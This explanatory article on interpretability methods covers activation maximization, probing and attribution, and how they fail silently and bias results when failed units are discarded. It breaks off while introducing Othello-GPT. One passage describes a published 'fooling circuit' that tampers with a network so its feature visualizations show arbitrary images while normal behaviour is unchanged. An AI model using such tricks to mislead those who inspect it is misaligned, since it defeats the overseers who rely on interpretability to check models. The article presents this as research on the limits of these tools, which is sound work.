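# Silent failures of optimization-based interpretability methods and the bias from discarding them

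## What do these methods do, and what is a silent failure?

A neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good enough, and nobody decides in advance what each part will do. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts do after training. Many of its methods use optimization, in which a computer fits or searches for something, such as the image that one part of the network responds to most strongly, and researchers study the result. Sometimes the search fails but still returns an output. If researchers then discard that part of the network, they may describe the whole network based only on the parts where the method worked.

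### Units, activations and gradients

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, weights them, adds them up and passes on a single number, called its activation for that input. In image networks, the same neuron often repeats at every position in the picture, and the full set of copies is called a channel. A "unit" is whichever part a researcher has chosen to study, whether a neuron, a channel or a group of neurons.

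Many networks then apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the sum. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(s) = max(s, 0). For example, a neuron with two inputs might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). For the input (1, 0), the sum is 1 and so is the activation. For (0, 1), the sum is −2 and the activation is 0.

The gradient lists how fast the activation changes as each input changes. At (1, 0) it is (2, −1), so a small increase in the first input raises the activation by twice as much, and a small increase in the second lowers it. At (0, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), because a small change to either input leaves the sum below zero. This follows from the ReLU's derivative, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024, *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*). The gradient at (0, 1) therefore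 gives no indication that a different input would activate the neuron.

### What each method takes in and returns

Activation maximization borrows its idea from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, survey ways to construct such "preferred stimuli" for artificial networks. The method takes in a trained network, a chosen unit and a starting image, usually random noise. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the aim is to find the x that makes a(x) as large as possible. The search leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels, in small steps along the gradient:

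new x = old x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The researcher picks the step size ε by trial. The search stops at a set activation or after a set number of steps, and returns the current image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the procedure this way. The problem is non-convex, so the activation can have many local maxima, and a search that only moves toward higher activation may stop at a low one. With no other constraint, the search also tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximize a(x) − R(x). For images, the method is also called feature visualization.

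In probing, the researcher chooses a property and looks for it in the network. They collect a layer's activations on many inputs, label each input for the property, and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from the network's activations. The simplest probes are linear and compute softmax(Wh + b) from a list of activations h. Training sets the weights W and the offsets b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The method's output is a measure of the probe's performance, such as accuracy.

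Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes for predicting an image's class were wrong 94% of the time after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% of the time after the last. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as activation maximization can. But a linear probe can still miss a property that the layer encodes nonlinearly, however well the training goes.

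Attribution explains a single output f(x) of a network by assigning a number to each part of the input x. For a picture, these numbers form a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the formulas. Saliency, the oldest gradient-based version, is the size of the gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, for each pixel i. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to x, and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of a late layer in an image network, weighting each by its average gradient, and applies a ReLU to the sum.

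These three methods evaluate a formula and don't search for anything. Two other attribution methods do optimize. LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The model's coefficients become the attribution. Mask methods search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the output most. Both groups go wrong in the same way. Each method returns a complete map for almost any network and any input, but the map's meaning depends on choices it doesn't show, such as the baseline or the way of hiding pixels.

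All of this assumes a sensible unit of study, and single neurons are often poor units because many respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular remedy, a family of methods that includes the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers study latents as they used to study neurons. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, too many for people to inspect one by one.

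### Failure without a warning

A silent failure is a run that misses its aim but returns an output with no error or warning. The arithmetic is correct, but no step compares the output with the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer before the run. Practitioners run into this often. *Failure Modes*, a page in the documentation of the feature visualization library Lucid, calls visualization that does not work "a very common situation" and adds that some of the reasons are probably still unknown. This remark is based on experience, not on a count of failures.

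Some failures produce a degenerate output that carries no information about the unit, such as a uniform image, a map of zeros, or a probe that predicts the same label every time. In *GradCam*, a thread on the user forum of the PyTorch software library, Francesco_Grimaldi reported a Grad-CAM map that was zero throughout. Someone replied that the gradients might be mostly negative, perhaps because the output had saturated. That could explain the zeros, because the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero if the weighted sum of channels is negative at every position, even when parts of the image strongly affected the network's output. A degenerate probe is harder to spot than an empty map because it can still have high accuracy. If 90% of the words in a test set are not verbs, a probe that always predicts "not a verb" is 90% accurate.

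Other outputs look fine but are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted the sentences' sentiment with some accuracy. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect with handwritten digits, where the random layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Their measurement was sound, since random layers can make digits easier to separate, but it would be a mistake to attribute the result to training.

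*LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports the same problem with two methods of reading meaning out of language models. Both looked convincing under the standard tools until the researchers added diagnostic controls, which showed that the methods' premises did not hold. The output alone doesn't reveal this kind of failure, which is why Sharkey and colleagues find it hard to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones.

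The remaining kind of silent failure occurs when a method finds nothing and the researcher concludes that nothing is there. Belinkov quotes two published examples. Hupkes and colleagues took low probe accuracy to suggest that a network does not represent the information at all. Adi and colleagues drew nearly the same conclusion but allowed that the information might be present in a form that is not useful.

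*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) supports the more cautious reading. It proves that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the network's internal representations of them must differ, but that identical readings don't show whether the representations differ when the probe can merge distinct ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, researchers gain strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. The two positions are compatible because a varied set of failed probes can make it much more likely that the information is missing without making it certain, though a single failed probe raises that likelihood much less.

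Attribution methods can also produce false nulls. Sarpong and Commey give a simple example, the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with the input at x = 1. Setting the input to 0 would lower the output from about 0.993 to 0, so the input is responsible for the whole output. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a slope of only 0.034. Saliency measures that slope, so a reader who takes it for importance will conclude that the input hardly matters.

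### One blank image, three explanations

A researcher who runs activation maximization on a unit can get back a flat gray square for three quite different reasons.

The search may have failed. For example, the two-input neuron from earlier responds well at (1, 0), but a search that starts at (0, 1) has a gradient of zero and never moves. Linse and colleagues demonstrate the same problem on a function whose best input they know in advance. The function sums the ReLU of every pixel, so a white image maximizes it, but pixels that start below zero have a gradient of zero and the search doesn't move them. If the procedure also blurs the image at every step, as many do, the remaining starting noise fades toward a uniform gray.

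The unit may also be dead, meaning that it never activates on the inputs examined. Whether a unit counts as dead therefore depends on which inputs are examined. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained ReLU networks on four image collections. For each class, they counted the neurons in the last hidden layer that did not activate on any training image of that class. The average share ranged from 24% to 56% across the collections, and most of these neurons were active for other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 4,095 of the layer's 4,096 neurons were dead for some classes and active for others. A researcher who had looked only at images of one class would have judged about half the layer dead, and would have been wrong about nearly all of those neurons.

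The last possibility is that the unit is active but has no single preferred pattern. Such units exist. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing faulty machine-written explanations of a network's features, has a separate category for features whose activating examples share no discernible pattern, so that users do not blame the explanation for a property of the feature. It is less certain that such a unit would give a blank image, since the GoogLeNet unit gave recognizable pictures. But a blank image is possible under the penalized objective a(x) − R(x). If R(x) penalizes contrast between neighboring pixels, and no pattern raises the activation by more than it raises the penalty, then a flat image is the best answer and the search has found it.

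The gray square looks the same in all three cases but has different implications for the network. A layer of 100 units might give 60 clear pictures, 20 muddled ones and 20 blank ones. If the search failed on the blank units, we learn nothing about them, and anywhere from 60 to 80 units could have a clear pattern. If those units are dead, a fifth of the layer is idle on the inputs examined, and 60 of the 80 working units, or 75%, have a clear pattern. If they are active but have no preferred pattern, all 100 units are working and the figure is 60%. In that last case, the researcher also has a reason to doubt that single neurons are the right thing to study. *Feature Visualization* drew the same lesson from its cats and cars.

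The researcher first has to notice the failure, which is easy with one gray square and much harder with a convincing but wrong picture among millions of latents. The researcher then has to decide whether to rerun the search from another starting point, keep the unit in the count as unresolved, or drop it from the study. If the dropped units differ from the remaining ones in the property being studied, the result for the remaining units suffers from selection bias.

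## Why does activation maximization produce blank or misleading images?

Activation maximization fails in two broad ways. Sometimes the search stalls and ends with a flat gray image or something close to its starting noise. Other times it reaches a high activation, but the image misrepresents what the unit does on ordinary photographs. Researchers understand stalled searches fairly well, and many of the fixes are simple. Misleading images are harder to fix because a better search does not necessarily help.

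### The search step

In practice, each step does more than add the gradient to the image. Linse and colleagues use this version:

x ← R(x + μ · g/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, ‖g‖ is its length and μ is the step size. Dividing by the length makes a weak gradient move the image as far as a strong one. R is a regularization step, such as a slight blur or a small rotation, that discourages fragile patterns. Their images have 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and start as random noise on a gray background. They set μ to 25, which changes a typical value by about 0.06 per step.

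To compute the gradient g, the computer runs the image forward through the network, then works backward from the unit, multiplying by each layer's slopes. A pixel influences the unit along many paths, and its gradient is the sum of the products along those paths.

### Inactive ReLUs block the gradient

An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so a path through it adds nothing to g. Suppose we maximize the sum-of-ReLUs function from the last section, starting from an image with four pixels at 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The two positive pixels have a slope of 1 and increase to 1 (white), while the two negative pixels have a slope of 0 and never change. The search ends with a total of 2, although an all-white image would score 4. The run looks normal because the total rises from 0.4 to 2 and then levels off.

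If all four pixels start below zero, the whole gradient is zero. Dividing it by its length can't help, because a zero gradient has no direction, so the search returns the noise it started from. The same thing happens in a real network when the chosen unit is inactive on the starting image, because the unit's own ReLU makes the gradient zero along every path.

One way around this is to maximize the unit's sum before the ReLU, which has a useful gradient even when it is negative. The Lucid tutorial does this with targets such as "mixed4a_pre_relu". ReLUs in earlier layers can still block the gradient.

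Lucid's redirected ReLU gives the same output as an ordinary one, but it can let the gradient through while it is inactive, so the search can start. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, a documentation page for a library that borrows the technique, describes replacing the network's ReLU modules with redirected versions for the first 16 steps. The ordinary gradient then returns, so a unit that is still inactive at step 17 can stall as before. The replacement also skips any ReLU that the network's code calls as a plain function, and a user who doesn't know this may think the whole network has the fix.

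### Slow pixels and local maxima

Some networks use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. This keeps the gradient nonzero but makes it uneven. If s = 0.1 and each step moves positive pixels by 0.1, a pixel at 0.3 turns white in 7 steps. A pixel at −0.5 moves by only 0.01 per step, so it needs 50 steps to reach zero and another 10 to turn white. Linse and colleagues call this a "race of patterns". A run that stops after 10 steps shows white specks on gray, which a researcher could mistake for the unit's preferred texture. In a deep network the slopes multiply, so with s = 0.1, a path through three leaky ReLUs with negative inputs carries a thousandth of the gradient.

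More steps would fix that problem, but they don't fix a local maximum. Linse and colleagues' example, for a single pixel, is

f(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x), with s = 0.1

At x = 1 the first term is 1 and the second is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, so f reaches its maximum of 0.98. At x = −1 the first term is −0.1 and the second is 0.2, so f = 0.1. At x = 0, f = 0. For positive x the slope is 0.98, so the search moves x up to 1 (white). For negative x the slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so f rises as x falls toward −1 (black). A pixel that starts at −0.5 therefore increases f at every step and ends at −1, where f = 0.1.

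Restarts don't fix this problem in a larger image of this kind. If noise puts half the pixels below zero, those pixels end up black, and the average value is about 0.54 instead of 0.98. Another restart turns a different half black and reaches almost the same average. A researcher who compared only the final activations would see that the runs agree closely and might conclude that the search had found the maximum.

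These are toy functions, and it does not follow that searches in real networks do as badly. Erhan and colleagues, who introduced activation maximization in 2009, found that different random starts led reliably to the same maximum. Their networks were smaller than today's, though, and used smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Linse and colleagues suspected that modern networks are worse and tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier. Their method, ProxyGrad, leaves the network's outputs alone but computes the gradient as if its ReLUs were leaky. They then measured the activation of the finished images in the original network. The approximate averages were:

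| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | Altered backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

Without regularization, the ordinary search was 20% behind after 10 steps and 9% behind after 500, so part of the gap was due to its slower progress. With regularization, it was still 23% behind at the end. Nobody knows the true maximum for these units, so the real shortfall could be larger. The experiment covers only one network's class units, the final units that each stand for one category of object, so it doesn't give a failure rate for units earlier in the network.

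The altered gradient can also produce misleading images, because it is no longer the gradient of the network under study. With the slope set to 0.3, far above the useful range, the image optimized for the class "poncho" showed something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that part of ResNet18 specializes in faces and dominates the altered gradient. They got their clearest images with a slope of 0.075 and advise trying several values.

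Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also alter only the backward pass, but they replace the ReLU's on-off switch with a gradual one. A ReLU whose input is just below zero passes back much of the gradient, and one whose input is far below zero passes back almost none. Ten steps of their method added recognizable ostrich necks and beaks to photographs with no ostrich in them, while the ordinary gradient mostly added noise under the same settings. They evaluated these changes as explanations of the original photograph, so their measurements don't show whether the method finds higher maxima from a blank start.

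### Settings that blank or scramble the picture

According to *Failure Modes*, visualizations of a new model most often fail because the pixel values are in the wrong range. Some models take values from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 1, 0 to 255, or −117 to 138, and the documentation often omits the range. Suppose a model takes values from −117 to 138, which is the usual 0 to 255 with 117 subtracted, but the search keeps its image between 0 and 1. On the usual scale, every pixel then lies between 117 and 118. The model receives an almost uniform gray whatever the search does, so units that need contrast can't respond. The researcher may not notice, because plotting software that takes values from 0 to 1 will show the same image in full contrast. *Failure Modes* suggests finding a script that runs the model on real images and copying its preparation steps.

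A search with no robustness transformations tends to return the fine-grained noise described in the last section. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counters this by randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image after each step. The simplest transformation is jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels. To see why it works, suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ over neighboring pixels. The alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 gives it an activation of 4. Shifting the pattern by one pixel changes the activation to −4, so the average over the two positions is 0 and the search no longer favors the pattern. A broad patch of one color looks the same after the shift, so it still affects the units that respond to it.

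Max-pooling layers cause a different problem. They shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block, for example 0.5 from a block of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. *Failure Modes* warns that visualizing right after such a layer often pulls features into clumps, which leaves the image vaguely nonsensical. The page doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that only the position that held the 0.5 receives any gradient in the backward pass, so the search strengthens the position that was already ahead. The arrangement of features would then depend on where the starting noise was strongest. Visualizing the layer before the pooling avoids the problem.

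Finally, regularization can outweigh the activation term and flatten the image even for a unit with a clear preference. Suppose a striped pattern with contrast c adds 3c to the activation, and the penalty for differences between neighboring pixels is λc. With λ = 2, raising the contrast increases the activation more than the penalty, so the stripes appear. With λ = 5, it increases the penalty more than the activation, so the best image is flat.

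The right amount of regularization varies between units. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximization to a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They visualized both the layer's raw channels and the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and tried smoothing penalties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on six examples of each. A penalty of 0.5 gave the best pictures for most channels. For most latents, even 0.5 started to wash out the structure, and the two higher settings produced nearly uniform images. Researchers who tuned the penalty on channels and then applied it to latents would get many blank pictures and could wrongly conclude that the latents have no visual meaning.

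The starting image, the regularization strength and the stage of image generation mattered as much. Every search that began from random noise ended in noise. The researchers got readable pictures only when they started from an image the generator had made while they amplified the latent being studied. One latent gave a muddy, crowd-like texture under weak regularization and clear cables under stronger regularization, and the cables matched the real images that activated it most. Another gave human figures at two stages of image generation and plain images at a third. So whether either latent looked interpretable depended on choices unrelated to the latent. However, the researchers made those choices by eye, and the starting image may have supplied some of the recognizable content. A readable picture is therefore weaker evidence here than one from a search that began with noise.

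### High activation with a misleading picture

Activation maximization can produce misleading images even when the search succeeds. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove a raw channel to 11.7, when it normally reaches about 3, but most of the images were noise that changed with the random seed. Researchers can at least see that something is wrong with such images. A clear, attractive image that has little to do with the unit's normal function is a more serious concern. Most of the evidence for this problem comes from the style of visualization that *Feature Visualization* popularized in 2017.

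Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They took Inception-V1, an image classifier, and two of its units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. The two are easy to tell apart, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. In simplified form, the rest of their "fooling circuit" is

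B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During visualization, E = 0, so C is zero and the search climbs the donut unit. The new unit A responds only to feathers in photographs, yet its visualization is a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of an entire layer this way, in one case with the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

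They also produced misleading images without a detector. Visualizations in their ResNet-50 network produced much larger activations than photographs did, so they added units with a threshold that no photograph in the training set reached. These units were inactive in normal use but determined the result of the search. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

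Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, and the researchers doubt that this will often happen. But the tricks show that a network can process visualizations along one route and photographs along another. Geirhos and colleagues then looked for such a split in an ordinary Inception-V1. They used the class units in its last layer, where the right answer is known, and compared the activations that visualizations and photographs produced in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A visualization and a photograph of the same class scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose in the final third.

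For most of the network, the visualization of a cat had no more in common with a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. This is strong evidence against reading these pictures as a record of how the network recognizes cats. The cause of the gap is less clear, because visualizations also differ from photographs in color, background and repetition, and the score doesn't separate those differences from differences in the features that matter for the class. The measurement also covers only one network and provides little evidence about units in the middle layers, where researchers use visualization most because they don't already know what the units detect.

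The third part of the paper is a proof that applies even when the search is perfect. Suppose a visualization gives the exact inputs where a function f reaches its maximum and minimum, along with both values, and someone wants to use it to predict f(x) for a new input x. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that f is a neural network, or that it is piecewise linear, or that it only increases. No rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

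To see the idea behind the proof, take two increasing functions that both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. One stays near 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply, while the other is already near 1 at x = 0.1. Their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.5 one is near 0 and the other near 1, so any single guess of the value there is off by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

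This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualizations of trained networks are usually uninformative, since training may rarely produce functions like those in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

How much the pictures help in practice is a question for experiments with people. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants nine reference images for a unit of Inception-V1. They also showed two copies of a photograph that activates the unit strongly, each with a square of a single color covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The crowdsourced participants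 scored as follows:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural photographs | 67 ± 3% |
| Both kinds | 67 ± 3% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% |

The visualizations improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Simply picking the copy with the main object showing, without considering the unit, was correct 63% of the time. The study undercuts the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response better than photographs can. We can't tell from the study whether the visualizations helped so little because the search had failed or because even the best image reveals little about the unit.

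### What newer methods improve

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 method fails on large modern networks however many transformations it uses, because fine-grained noise eventually gets through. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs and lets the search change only where the peaks and troughs fall. This keeps fine noise from building up, because natural photographs contain little of it.

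Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-square experiment with 174 people, using class units from three networks. Participants did better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. The 2017 method did worse here than in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, perhaps because two of the three networks are harder to visualize than Inception-V1.

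Making images look natural can lower the activation they reach. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, noise and transparency mask from MACO, the average activation rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real ones. A search can therefore fall short of the maximum because it failed or because its designers chose readable images over higher activation, and the activation alone doesn't distinguish the two. Because MACO is constrained to produce natural-looking images, it may also be unable to draw an odd texture that a unit has learned to rely on if natural photographs rarely contain it.

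Few papers measure failure directly, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did so in *VITAL*. They generated an image for each ImageNet class and classified it with the same network. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of MACO images and 21% of images from the 2017 method. For MACO, the share ranged from 9% to 66% across networks. The searches were meant to raise the activation of the intended class, but they often raised another class more. For example, an image generated for "Maltese dog" was classified as a silky terrier. Linse and colleagues, however, report that ResNet18 recognized nearly all of their ProxyGrad images, so the failure rate also depends on the method and its settings.

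VITAL matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. It collects real images relevant to the unit, records how strongly they activate the channels in several layers, and searches for an image with a similar distribution of activations. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of the resulting images correctly. A separate model, CLIP, recognized 67% of them, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. VITAL also did better in a study with 58 people.

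The supplement to *VITAL* tests 90 units inside ResNet50 for which the correct image is unknown. It compares synthetic images with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. If the search finds the maximum, its image should activate the unit more than the real ones do almost every time. Images from the 2017 method did so in about 31% of comparisons, MACO images in 26% and VITAL images in 56%. So for many of these units, a photograph already in the training set activated the unit more than the synthetic image did. Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite in the same type of network, so researchers have to measure whether a synthetic image exceeds the natural range instead of assuming it does.

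VITAL's success also depends on the real images that guide it. Its pictures will tend to resemble those images, so they provide less independent evidence about the unit than a search from noise would. They are also less likely to reveal a preference for something missing from the collection. VITAL still fails on some classes. On one large network, its pictures for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal.

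Other researchers use an image generator to keep the results realistic, but then it is hard to tell which details come from the generator and which from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed regularizers may introduce outside biases, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid them. All of these methods need a standard for what counts as a reasonable image, and that standard can't be derived from the unit alone.

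### Choosing among restarts

Running the search several times and keeping the image with the highest activation isn't enough to prevent misleading results, as Bladon and Bent (2026) show in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a neural network that predicts human brain activity from videos, sound and text. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would raise its predicted activity in seven brain regions, with five restarts for each. Neuroscientists already know roughly what these regions respond to, so the researchers could compare the images with what they expected to see.

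For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, all five restarts produced face-like features such as eyes and noses, but the restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The highest-scoring image had a predicted activity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. At that level, part of the activation can come from patterns that don't look like anything. A color version of the search reached almost the same activity as the grayscale one (0.343 against 0.339), but its face was covered in a fine texture.

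Bladon and Bent recommend looking at all the restarts and choosing a representative picture by eye. That works when researchers know what to expect, but for an unfamiliar unit it makes it easy to pick the picture that fits their guess. Their main figure illustrates the risk, since they disclosed that they had replaced one of its face panels with the clearest face they had ever produced. Agreement between restarts doesn't establish what a unit responds to either. The region that responds to places and scenes gave the most consistent pictures, but they showed parallel lines, and the researchers declined to call them scenes.

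### Text inputs

The search is harder with text because words can't be changed gradually, as the brightness of a pixel can. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The search can use the gradient to improve an embedding, but the result usually doesn't match any token. Replacing it with the nearest token gives real text but can lose most of the activation gained.

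The alternative is to search over tokens directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, far too many to try. Changing one token at a time leaves 500,000 options per step, and a program can use the gradient to pick out the promising ones. But this search can also get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose a unit responds only to the phrase "New York" and the search starts from "old cat". Changing one word can give "New cat" or "old York", but neither activates the unit. The search finds no improvement and stops, even though "New York" is only two changes away. It returns "old cat", a readable phrase that, unlike a gray square, does not look like a failure.

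## How do probes fail without warning?

Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so a misleading result usually comes from the data, the labels or how researchers interpret the score. Probes trained without labels can also fail during optimization.

### Training and scoring

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from a language model's activations h whether a sentence is in the past tense, and keeps some of the labeled sentences, often a fifth, for testing. For a yes-or-no property like this, a linear probe computes

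p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A confident right answer (q = 0.9) costs 0.11, and a confident wrong one (q = 0.1) costs 2.30.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test sentences for which p falls on the correct side of 0.5. If only 5% of the sentences are in the past tense and the activations contain no information about tense, the probe minimizes its loss by outputting p = 0.05 for every sentence. Like the earlier probe that always predicted "not a verb", it has a high accuracy (95%).

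The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) reveals this probe's failure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. With 5 past-tense sentences and 95 others, there are 475 pairs. The constant probe gives both sentences in each pair the same score, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 237.5/475 = 0.5.

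AUROC can also hide a failure, because it doesn't depend on the classification threshold. A probe that gives 0.4 to every past-tense sentence and 0.2 to every other sentence has a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every sentence as not past tense.

### High scores that come from the probe

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, with little information from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily this happens. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

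For comparison, they also trained the same probes on a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags can't be predicted from grammar, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
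|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe could memorize almost any list of tags. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe could have reached its 97.3% accuracy largely by recognizing each word and looking up its usual tag. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

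Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is which, rather than represent parts of speech better.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks. The paper tested a method that scored 74% on random tags. That score made the method look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on the assumption that the network's activations can't help with random tags, but they do help, because they identify the word and the tag depends only on the word. Low selectivity therefore doesn't establish where a high score came from, or that the network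 lacks the property.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to test for other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the success labels among states from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

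Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can extract information that a network encodes but doesn't use, for example because it carries over from the embeddings of the input words. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is 1 for the past tense and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the network computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can read the tense perfectly from h₂, yet h₂ has no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

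### A null result caused by the labels

Probes can also miss information that a network encodes and uses. A clear example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, so the researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the board.

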